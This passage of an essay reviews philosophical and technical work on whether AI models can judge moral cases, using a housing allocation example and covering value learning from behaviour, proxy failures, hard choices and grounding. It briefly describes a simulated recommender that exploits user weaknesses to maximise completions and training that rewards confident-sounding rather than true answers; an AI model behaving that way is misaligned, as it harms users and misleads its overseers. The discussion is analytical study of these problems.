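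Sparrow and Flenady then need only one more premise, that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, and they think most writers on the subject already accept it. If asserting is an act for which the speaker must be responsible, machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs do not count as testimony. Sparrow and Flenady compare machines to Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not told her so. They think a machine's output becomes a reason for belief only when a person vouches for it.

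But the parrot is right every time. Sparrow and Flenady accept that outputs can track the facts, and that it may be enough for a person of sound judgement to have observed the machine's reliability over time. So the office can learn from their argument whose name must go on the recommendation, but not how good the recommendation is.

It does show that vouching for a model can be difficult. Anyone can check the parrot by looking at what it is looking at. A caseworker who wants to vouch for a housing model has no such independent check. She can compare its answers with her colleagues', or look up which households still had a home a year later, but neither would show who should have got each flat. Sparrow's earlier claim about reliability may be right in this respect, since a moral adviser can have a success rate that is very hard to establish.

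In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the way models produce text. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer in this respect, partly for the reasons Searle and Harnad gave.

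Keshet's title refers to the last step in producing a word, when the program usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same two files can therefore produce "the man" on one run and "the mother" on the next. Keshet points out that this random variation is not a change of mind, because no one has chosen either answer. A person who chooses weighs reasons and takes the result as her own.

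Keshet is right that sampling a token isn't choosing, but developers can remove the random draw by having the program always take the most probable token. The model processes the information about the man's illness earlier, when it computes the probabilities, and that computation may or may not take account of reasons. Keshet says it reflects only statistical patterns. He also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pretraining, but the answers that developers reward in post-training are often sampled.

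Keshet grants that people can judge a model's outputs correct or incorrect. One of his examples does concern reliability, since a model may assert that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Freire and colleagues describe a similar trait as pluralism, meaning that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable one. The office can measure this inconsistency without settling whether the model is an agent. If it runs the same two files a hundred times and the model recommends the man 55 times and the mother 45 times, then either the model's recommendation is worth little in this case or the case is very close. The office would have the same doubt if two caseworkers disagreed.

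### What a social life teaches

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita argues that machines lack not only the standing to make such decisions but also the knowledge. On his account, high-stakes decisions combine facts about the situation with moral considerations about how people treat one another and what they may owe each other. Combining the two requires what he calls relational moral knowledge, the dispositions that people develop by living with others and seeing how they react. He concludes that machines cannot have this knowledge because they cannot have those experiences.

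DeVita's example is an emergency room after a pile-up, with more casualties than the staff can treat. The doctors must weigh the patients' injuries, ages, medications and chances of survival against one another and against the hospital's resources, and revise the order of treatment as patients get worse or new ones arrive. He contends that this mixture of fact and value is too complex to compute.

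If so, a machine would make wrong decisions. But the argument depends on the claim that a machine without social experience can't have relational knowledge, and DeVita supports this mainly by saying that it is hard to imagine how a machine could acquire such knowledge. People also put a good deal of what they learn from living together into letters, novels and written complaints. How much of it a reader can recover from these texts is an open question, and what anyone finds imaginable can't settle it. DeVita also cites a poisoning that followed advice from ChatGPT, and lawsuits that blame the chatbot for a suicide and a killing. He acknowledges that such cases are rare. They show that systems have failed people in danger, but not that a lack of social experience was the cause.

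DeVita argues against Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who propose training a system to help decide who receives a donated kidney. The system would learn from surveys which features people consider relevant, such as medical compatibility and time on the waiting list, and its makers would correct the data for bias and add ethical rules. DeVita considers the objection that a system with enough data on human judgements needs no moral knowledge of its own. He replies that what people would judge right may not be right, and that somebody must choose whose judgements to use. Even agreement on the relevant features does not settle whether health counts for more than waiting time.

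So a perfect predictor of human verdicts could still be wrong, but exactly where the people it predicts are wrong. If it predicted the best emergency doctors in the country, its verdicts would be as good as theirs. A doctor with thirty years on the ward faces the same question about health and waiting time, and equally experienced colleagues answer it differently, so a social life doesn't close the real gaps that DeVita's replies identify.

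### Whether a machine could be wise

Aristotle distinguished good character, which reliably produces the right reactions, from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons illustrate the difference with the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's comparison of nice teenagers and wise adults. Nice teenagers want to do the right thing and usually manage it in familiar situations. Wise adults also know when to break a rule and what to do instead. Groff and Symons accept for the sake of argument that a machine trained on many praiseworthy decisions could reach the level of the nice teenager. They argue that it could never go further, because practical wisdom doesn't follow rules or generalisations from past cases, and these are all a trained system has.

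Of all these arguments, Groff and Symons's most directly predicts wrong verdicts. They expect these in situations unlike the training cases and wherever two values conflict. In one example, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, a night's journey away. The teenager insists that a promise is a promise. In medicine, respect for the individual patient may favour one use of resources while fairness across the population favours another. Groff and Symons ask how a system trained on both principles would know which should prevail. A third set of training examples could rank them, but that ranking might itself need to be ranked. They expect the system to share the teenager's other faults, including black-and-white thinking and a tendency to conform.

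If the regress is a problem for anyone, it is a problem for people too. A wise adult who breaks her promise about the geraniums to go to the concert has no master rule that ranks promises against concerts, and at some point she stops looking for further rules and decides. Groff and Symons would say that she exercises a power that isn't a matter of regularities. Yet her verdicts presumably depend on the facts, so she should decide two situations alike if they are alike in every respect. In that case her decisions follow a pattern, even if nobody can write it down, and a system might learn to follow it from examples, much as neural networks learn to recognise faces without anyone stating a rule. We can't settle from the definition of phronesis whether enough examples exist or how far a system can go beyond them.

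Groff and Symons concede that little of their argument will persuade a Kantian or a utilitarian. Their evidence about machines is also dated, since it comes from early ChatGPT and a DeepMind chatbot that was trained to follow 19 rules and could not decide between them when they conflicted. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar wrote in 2026 that leading models find the morally relevant features of new cases and combine them into reasoned judgements. Some researchers now treat machine wisdom as a design goal.

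The comparison with the teenager suggests a good test for the housing model. Suppose the office's rule is that the sicker applicant comes first, but according to a note at the back of the man's file, the flat is on the fourth floor and the lift has been out of order since March. A nice teenager would give him the flat, while a wise official would first ring him to ask whether he can manage the stairs.

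## The view that records of human choices do not determine the right decision

Even if a model rings an applicant for a flat, understands his answer as well as any official would, and has studied every file the housing office has closed since 1990, some researchers would deny that it can work out who should get the flat. They accept that it understands the records, but they think the records fit too many accounts of what the people who made them were trying to achieve, and that more records of the same sort would fit just as many.

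### Many motives for one habit

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for observing what people do and working back to what they want. Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption, since people also make systematic mistakes. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- A policy, π, is what she does in each state, meaning each situation she might face.
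- A reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1 for how much she values it.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. All her skill, haste and bias belong to the planner.

A person's policy π is what she would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. A planner p, which turns reward functions into policies, and a reward function R together explain her behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for an observer, in which it already knows all of π. They prove that for every reward function, some planner turns it into π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so her behaviour does not rule out any values.

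Suppose a caseworker gets two files every week, one for household A, which is always a family with children, and one for household B, which is always a single adult. She always picks A. The first three explanations of her choices in the table are ones that Armstrong and Mindermann construct and call degenerate. Her colleagues might offer the last.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What an assistant should do on her behalf |
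|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Picks A regardless of what she values | Anything, since no outcome matters to her |
| Greedy planner, (p_g, R_π) | Picking A scores 1, picking B scores 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Give the flat to A |
| Anti-greedy planner, (−p_g, −R_π) | Picking A scores −1, picking B scores 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Give the flat to B |
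| Her colleagues' explanation | The household in greater need should get the flat | Opens the family's file first, finds need in it, and never gets to the other | Give the flat to whichever household needs it more |

All four explanations predict her choices perfectly. Watching her on a quiet day, when she has time for both files, would not show which one is right, because π already includes quiet days. If she would pick B on those days, the greedy explanation becomes that she values A on busy days and B on quiet ones, which fits her choices as well as before.

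An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation may do a lot of harm. The usual measure is regret, the gap between the best total reward available from a state s and the reward that a policy actually earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s)

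There is always some reward function, and so some possible set of values, on which the assistant's expected regret is at least half the worst possible. In the example of the flat, suppose that choosing the right household scores 1 and choosing the wrong one scores −1, and that the assistant gives the flat to A with probability q. Its expected regret is 2(1 − q) if A is right and 2q if B is right. One of these is always at least 1, which is half the worst possible regret of 2. The assistant therefore gets the best guarantee by tossing a fair coin, and watching the caseworker for twenty years doesn't improve it. The bound only limits what the assistant can guarantee, so an assistant that happens to guess her values correctly will do much better.

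### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity, in its most general mathematical form, does not favour the colleagues' explanation over the anti-greedy one, in which a woman spends her career doing the opposite of what she wants. Most readers will nevertheless feel that the colleagues' explanation is simpler.

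Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the caseworker's choices, so none can be much shorter than a program for π. The degenerate explanations are hardly any longer. The greedy one takes π and adds an instruction to give a score of 1 to whatever π does and then pick the highest score. The colleagues' explanation has to include much more, such as what counts as need and how much the caseworker will read before she stops. Describing real biases takes a lot of this kind of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

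Every explanation that pairs a reward function with a planner also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. The opposite reverses the sign of the reward function and reverses the planner to match, which adds only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person values from its exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a strange language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. The mirror-image result doesn't rely on this conjecture, and it is enough on its own to show that simplicity can't identify the right explanation.

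Perhaps an observer could look inside the person's head instead. In an example from an appendix, a poker player called Alice has a very strong hand and calls rather than folding. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. A printout of her reasoning would show which explanation is right, but only if labels in it such as "probability of winning" mean what they appear to mean, so Harnad's grounding problem also applies to a brain.

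### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes. Since the theorem also applies to humans, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which they did not get from observation alone.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not having a good time. Another is that a person's moral values should override her tastes when the two conflict. Programmers who correct "obvious" errors in a dataset may add such assumptions without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

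Gorman and Armstrong also simulate what happens when a system treats users' behaviour as a measure of what they value. Each of 150 imaginary users has real preferences about videos and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A recommender that knows both, and picks whatever the user is most likely to finish, gets about 77% of its videos watched to the end. One that picks what the user would like best gets about 46%. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else with the time, users average about −2.4 with the first recommender and +3 with the second. These figures follow from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they don't measure any real service, but they show how ranking recommenders by completed views could favour the worse one even when the viewing record is perfectly accurate.

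An obvious reply is that people also say which of their actions were mistakes. On Friday the caseworker might tell a colleague, "He should have had it. I was tired and never opened his file." Anyone in the office would take this as good evidence about what she values.

But saying it is also something she does, so it is part of π. The greedy explanation can account for it by saying that she values giving the flat to A and then telling people that she regrets it. The anti-greedy explanation can account for it too. To take her at her word, the observer must assume something about how speech relates to values, for instance that when people calmly call one of their own choices a mistake, the choice probably went against what they care about.

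This assumption is modest and usually true, but it needs exceptions. For example, the caseworker may be talking to a manager who is known to think that the office neglects single men. People also change their verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study by Slovic and Tversky on a famous puzzle in decision theory, in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some reversed their answers after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions in a survey can change what people report about their values. So somebody has to decide whether to count the caseworker's first statement, her last, or the one she would make after hearing from both households, and two careful observers could decide differently.

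A system may still be able to learn what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough for it to infer the rest from sufficient data. But their argument shows that a system can't start with no view about what matters and get one from the archive. Even a system that found the caseworker's true reward function would inherit any mistake she makes about what the office owes the two households.

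### What an assumption buys

Several papers from 2026 work out what an observer can infer about a person's preferences after making a definite assumption about that person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone still learning what works, such as a caseworker in her first year. The paper first assumes only that her average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify her best option by the very crude method of predicting that she most values whatever she did last. But it can't find out how much better that option is than the others. For any method of estimating her full reward function, there is some learner for whom the errors never shrink to zero.

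They get further by assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of each choice is then proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how consistently she follows her values. Once her habits have settled, the frequency of each choice reveals the difference in value:

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln(P(A)/P(B))

If she picks families 88% of the time and single adults 12%, the logarithm is about 2. The gap in value is then 2 if β is 1, but only 1 if β is 2, so someone has to supply β. Using the formula also means assuming that she values the more frequent choice more, which is false under the anti-greedy explanation.

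Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who misperceives the results of her own choices. She recognizes a real success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v, so an option that succeeds at rate μ seems to her to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). Suppose that hostel placements work out 80% of the time, but a caseworker hears about only half of the successes and assumes the other placements failed. Hostels therefore seem to her to work 40% of the time. She will make the same choices as an unbiased colleague in a town where hostels do work 40% of the time, and an observer that sees just their choices can only guess which caseworker it is watching.

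Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount bad news about an option one already trusts. The observer makes the trusted option fail several times in a row, and a biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have stopped. The proof assumes a particular model of how people learn, and the test can fail when the misperception is fixed. A housing office could not arrange failed placements for real families, so it would have to test its staff on invented cases or ask them targeted questions.

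In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Horter, Markham and colleagues build a normative assumption into the training of a language model. When developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, they normally treat every preference as equally reliable. Horter and colleagues instead have another language model estimate how likely each preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they give suspect preferences less weight. On questions about well-known biases, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way, even when three out of four training labels favoured the biased answer.

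Horter and colleagues tuned the method using questions that have agreed answers. For example, a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, however well the first description seems to fit her. There is no agreed answer about the flat. If a rater always favours the family, the judging model has to classify this as either a bias or a commitment to children's welfare, which is the question the office was trying to answer.

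### When the outcomes mislead

The problems described so far concern values, but records of what happened can also mislead a system about the facts. The best-known examples are two medical programs that predate current language models.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, describes a project from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at such high risk that they sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent these patients home. The most accurate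 model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because nobody could inspect it for other mistakes of this kind.

The records showed how patients fared with the usual treatment, but the doctors needed to know how they would fare without it. A housing office could make the same mistake. Suppose caseworkers arranged weekly visits for the families they worried about most, and most of those families kept their tenancies. A model trained on the outcomes might class such families as safe and recommend stopping the visits.

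In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* a different fault in a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more. Its cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so cost was a poor proxy for need. At the score that triggered an automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

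People found remedies for both problems. Caruana's group built a pneumonia model that shows the effect of each factor on a graph, so that a doctor can spot the line for asthma and correct it. Obermeyer's team worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on their measure. Each of the old programs learned only to predict one outcome from a table of patient data. A current language model has also learned from medical writing that describes asthma as a danger to people with pneumonia, and very probably from articles about these two cases. It may well warn a user who describes a similar dataset. But the fault can return if an office trains a model further on its own outcomes and rewards it for predicting them.

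The health-cost case also involved a normative assumption. Cost was the wrong thing to predict only if the extra care was meant for the sickest people. An insurer that only wanted to predict its future bills could have kept the original model.

### Choices with no best option

In all of these difficulties, there is a right answer that the records don't reveal. In the case of the flat, there may be no right answer. Moral pluralism doesn't settle whether there is one, since informed and sincere people can disagree even if a single ranking is correct and some of them have missed it. Several philosophers think that in many cases no such ranking exists.

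The legal philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls a choice hard when neither option is better than the other and the two are not equally good. She describes such options as "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects and their overall value is similar. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains the standard test for such cases, which is to improve one option slightly. If the man's claim and the mother's were exactly equal, one more week in a shelter would make his claim stronger than hers. Most people would say that it does not, in which case the claims weren't equal to begin with.

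Wang rejects the view that the claims have an exact order that people can't see, and reports that a minority of philosophers hold it. Wang's example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would still have been hard if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable she would be without him. Similarly, the housing office could learn everything about both households' next ten years and still have to compare a child's schooling with a man's heart health.

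Wang argues that programs built to optimise can't recognise a choice of this kind. They usually combine several aims into one weighted score, and no choice of weights can produce the result "on a par". Suppose the mother's household scores 8 for children's welfare and 3 for health, and the man scores 2 and 9. With a weight of 0.51 on children's welfare and 0.49 on health, she wins. If the weights are swapped, he wins. At 0.5 each they tie, but this is not the same as being on a par, because the smallest extra point for either would break the tie.

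The alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on one aim without doing worse on another. Both households would be on that list. But Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on such a list too, so two options can be listed even when the choice between them is easy. Researchers who modelled the allocation of donated livers used such a list to discard the policies that were worse in every respect and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

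Chang wants to change the design of these systems. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her one-year project, which uses simplified models. Under her design, a recruitment program would flag two candidates who are on a par and pass the choice to a hiring committee. The committee would decide which values matter most, and the program would use that decision in later cases.

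In an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that people resolve hard choices by commitment, so she does not think the committee's job is to discover something the program has missed. On her view, someone who commits herself to philosophy over law gains a new reason to be a philosopher, and no machine can do this for her. The interviewer objected that a system without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang answered with the example of parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be acceptable, but the child ends up living her parents' version of her life.

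This reply is persuasive about a person's own life. It's harder to apply to the flat, where the office makes the commitment and somebody else loses a home because of it. The mother could fairly ask why the office's decision to prioritise health should make her claim weaker than it was last week. A better answer than "we committed to it" would be that the office had the authority to set priorities and did so openly, before it knew who the applicants were. Chang also thinks that two options being on a par never in itself makes it permissible to toss a coin between them, though she allows that there can be outside reasons to do so, such as saving time. An office might have a good one, since a lottery stops officials from favouring their friends.

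Wang objects that Chang's criticism of current AI doesn't address language models, which can discuss several aims and describe a choice as hard. But when Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested four leading models on ethical dilemmas, the models reported being conflicted about difficult trade-offs and then made sweeping, decisive choices, according to Harvard's Ash Center. A housing model that described the decision as painful but recommended the family every time would not be flagging anything the office could use.

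### Not knowing what one ought to do

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, describes a related worry that lawyers have about judges. She calls it normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, and illustrates it with a self-driving car that must hit either one person or five. Even if good sensors established the car's speed, the state of the road and the likely injuries, its designers might still not know whether it should turn. Unlike Chang's hard choices, which have no best option, a choice made under normative uncertainty may have one, even though the person choosing does not know which it is.

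Cox disputes the argument that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and not to a human one. This argument depends on somebody knowing what "better" means. Its defenders might answer that if nobody knows, the designers should just pick an objective. Cox argues that picking one this way can lead to choices no rational person would make, because it violates a principle called dominance and ignores how much is at stake.

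The flat can illustrate both problems. Suppose the officials are 60% confident that they should serve whoever is in greatest need, and 40% confident that they should prevent repeat homelessness. The man's claim is ahead by 1 point on the first view, and the mother's is ahead by 10 on the second. A program built only on the likelier view picks the man, but weighting each view by the officials' confidence gives 0.6 points for him and 4 for her. Now suppose that two other households are in equal need, but one is much more likely to keep its tenancy. The program treats them as tied and may pick the household less likely to keep its tenancy. That choice would violate dominance, because neither view favours that household and the second counts against it.

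The arithmetic assumes that a point is worth the same on both views, and philosophers dispute whether such a common scale exists. Cox's criticism also fits a program with a fixed objective better than a language model. A language model can set out both views if the office asks, but the office would still have to supply the 60 and the 40.

Cox doesn't conclude that people's ability to explain themselves is a reason for them to keep making all such decisions. Cox argues that when a conscientious judge is unsure what she ought to do and responds rationally to that uncertainty, the reasons in her written opinion often differ from the ones that led to her decision. If Cox is right, the housing archive is less informative than it looks. An official who wrote "priority given on medical grounds" may have been torn between two principles and recorded only one.

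### Reasonable instead of right

If informed people can defend different answers, it seems wrong to mark a model down for failing to find the only correct one. Lazar thinks researchers shouldn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers, or that moral competence consists in matching them. He starts from Rawls's idea that liberal democracies presuppose much disagreement about deep moral questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose asking whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning that it falls within acceptable moral bounds, whether or not it matches a reference answer. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that test the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' judgements with some reference standard, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable.

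A model could recommend either household and meet this standard. It would fail if it chose the man because his surname came first in the alphabet, or chose the mother without considering his illness. This makes the model's task much easier, because avoiding every indefensible answer doesn't require knowing which defensible one is best.

Someone still has to set the bounds of what counts as reasonable, and they can't be read off past records. Housing officials have at times thought it reasonable to turn away unmarried mothers, and the files from those years would support them. So the reasonable standard also needs a normative assumption, though a weaker one than a complete ranking of households. Lazar's group, the MINT Research Lab, tries to reduce this dependence by testing mainly the quality of a model's reasoning, on the grounds that people probably disagree less about good reasoning than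 about verdicts. Its tests cover much the same abilities as Kilov and colleagues' list of the parts of moral competence, and also whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes measuring structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have. Consistency is worth testing, but an official who turned away every unmarried mother for the same stated reason would also have been consistent. A test meant to catch him has to include some judgement about which reasons are good.

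Whether a decision is acceptable may also depend on who makes it. Chen and Xie (2026) note in *The Alignment Target Problem* that people don't always judge an AI system as they would judge a person in the same situation. The public might therefore accept a recommendation from an experienced caseworker but not the same recommendation from a model, and even a perfect record of what good caseworkers did would not show this difference.

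The reasonable standard also lets an office treat similar people differently. The model could recommend a family over a sick man in March, then another sick man over another family in April, in nearly the same circumstances. Each decision is defensible, but the family that lost in April has a fair complaint. To answer it, the office would have to choose one of the reasonable policies, publish it and apply it to everyone, including people who would have done better under a different policy.

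## The view that judgement can be learned from human records

An office trying to write a fair allocation policy would probably start by reading what others have written about the problem, such as court rulings, complaints and arguments between councils and charities. A language model has processed far more of this material than any official could read, and some philosophers and AI researchers think it can learn how to judge from it. To defend this view, they have to explain how words learned from text could have meaning, and why a model can learn more from writing about right and wrong than from a list of past choices.

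### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller's octopus example assumes what it is supposed to prove, that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. Plenty of words mean something without referring to anything. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one, and they can work out where a king of San Francisco would live. Nor does "treaty" simply refer to a piece of paper, since a treaty is still valid after somebody destroys the paper.

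Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass or track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use scents. Nobody who knows the word has thought of all these possibilities, so they conclude that the possible stamps can't determine the concept. People know roughly that they pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers call a concept's relations to other concepts its *conceptual role*, and on this view that role provides most of the concept's meaning.

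Many of the words in a housing file fit this account well. A tenancy, for example, is not something anyone can see. A caseworker knows what one is because she knows that tenants pay rent, that a landlord can't simply change the locks, and that the agreement still holds if a tenant loses her copy.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach conceptual roles because people used their concepts to produce it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. They also cite a 1980 result showing that a record of one quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with many quantities that change over time. There is also more direct evidence. Researchers have matched word representations learned from different languages, and translated between the languages, without being told which words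 correspond. A model trained on text also recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, although it had never processed a colour image.

On this account, nobody can tell what a system means by its words without examining how its internal states relate to one another. Knowing that it was trained on text is not enough. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, and that models lack much of what people know about the goals behind their words. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and one that matters only for some concepts.

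Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that relations among words never connect them to anything outside language. They think such relations could at best give meaning to a few special words, such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. In the housing files, "tenancy" may get nearly all its meaning from its role in such inferences, but "his heart condition" has to refer to one particular man's heart, and a description that fits him could also fit many other people.

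### Inheriting a word from other people

People often refer to things they have never come across. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Lucy, who has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She never met the mathematician, and her only belief about him is false. She still refers to him when she says his name, because the people she learned it from used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may be in the same position. The strings in its training text have histories, and "Peano" occurs there because people were writing about Peano.

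*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that the history of a word matters but suggests that speakers' intentions matter too. This has some merit, since a parrot could also pick up "Peano" from Lucy's teacher, and few people would say that it was talking about a mathematician. Lucy presumably means to use the name as others do. Piantadosi and Hill would answer that a model, unlike a parrot, has rich internal states that represent a meaning and cause the words it produces, and that this is one kind of intention. People still disagree about whether it is the right kind.

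A caseworker who has read the man's file but never met him is in much the same position as Lucy. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's words can refer to him, just as Lucy's refer to Peano. But everything Lucy believes about Peano is wrong, so inheriting a word's reference from other speakers doesn't show that a speaker knows anything useful.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything inside the model is about the world, independently of how a person interprets it. They call this the vector grounding problem because models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding. The examples below apply them to the phrase "heart condition" in the man's file.

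| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The phrase and the man's actual illness |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sights, sounds or movements | The phrase and a memory of someone breathless on the stairs |
| Relational | A word and other words | The phrase and "angina", "cardiologist" or "fourth floor" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | The caseworker asks the man what he means by it |
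| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | The phrase and an entry in a medical database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them refers to the world. They make the same objection to Harnad's solution, because a sensory image of a horse is also a representation, and something still has to make it an image of horses.

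Two conditions for referential grounding come from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. First, an internal state must carry information about the thing because of some causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, the state must have the job of carrying this information. The second condition is needed to explain how a representation can be wrong, which smoke can't be. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and in some optical illusions they respond when no edge is there. This counts as a mistake because evolution preserved those cells for detecting real edges, just as it preserved hearts for pumping blood. In a language model, training gives internal states their jobs, as evolution does in the brain.

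Models meet the first condition fairly easily. People who had dealt with heart disease wrote about it, and their experience shaped the text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on others' experience in the same way. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model differs substantially from a person because it depends on other people's contact with the world for everything.

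The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training can give internal states a further function. Suppose raters always prefer the answer with fewer falsehoods. Post-training will then preserve an internal state that carries information about heart disease, because it helps the model produce true answers. How well the state performs its function now depends on facts about hearts as well as on which word comes next. Such a state can be grounded even in a model that makes mistakes, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

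The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should make the difference between meaning and no meaning, when models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since simple organisms can have internal states that mean something and a complex system could produce impressive outputs that mean nothing.

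Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of what the text describes than by memorising phrases. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal patterns that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers altered the pattern for one square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect ordinary text to produce such patterns only in limited areas.

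They deny that a camera or a robot body would provide grounding by itself, because the extra input still needs the right training history. They are more optimistic about recent robot systems whose training links images and movements to whether an action succeeded.

They imagine an untrained model whose weights are, by coincidence, identical to those of a fully trained one. On their account, nothing in the untrained model refers to anything, because it has no history. But identical weights produce identical calculations, so if the office gave both models the two files, they would have the same chance of recommending the man for the flat. Grounding of this kind therefore can't be what makes a recommendation correct. It may still matter to whether the model recommends him because of his illness, which is part of what Haas and colleagues mean by moral competence.

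On this account, what raters reward does affect the recommendation. If they can't tell which of two answers is true and choose the more confident one, training will favour states that help the model sound confident. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model may divide up the world differently from people. For example, a state that seems to track need might instead track how vividly applicants describe their hardship. The two would go together in most files, so nobody would notice the difference until someone applied who was in need but hated complaining.

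### A profile instead of a hook

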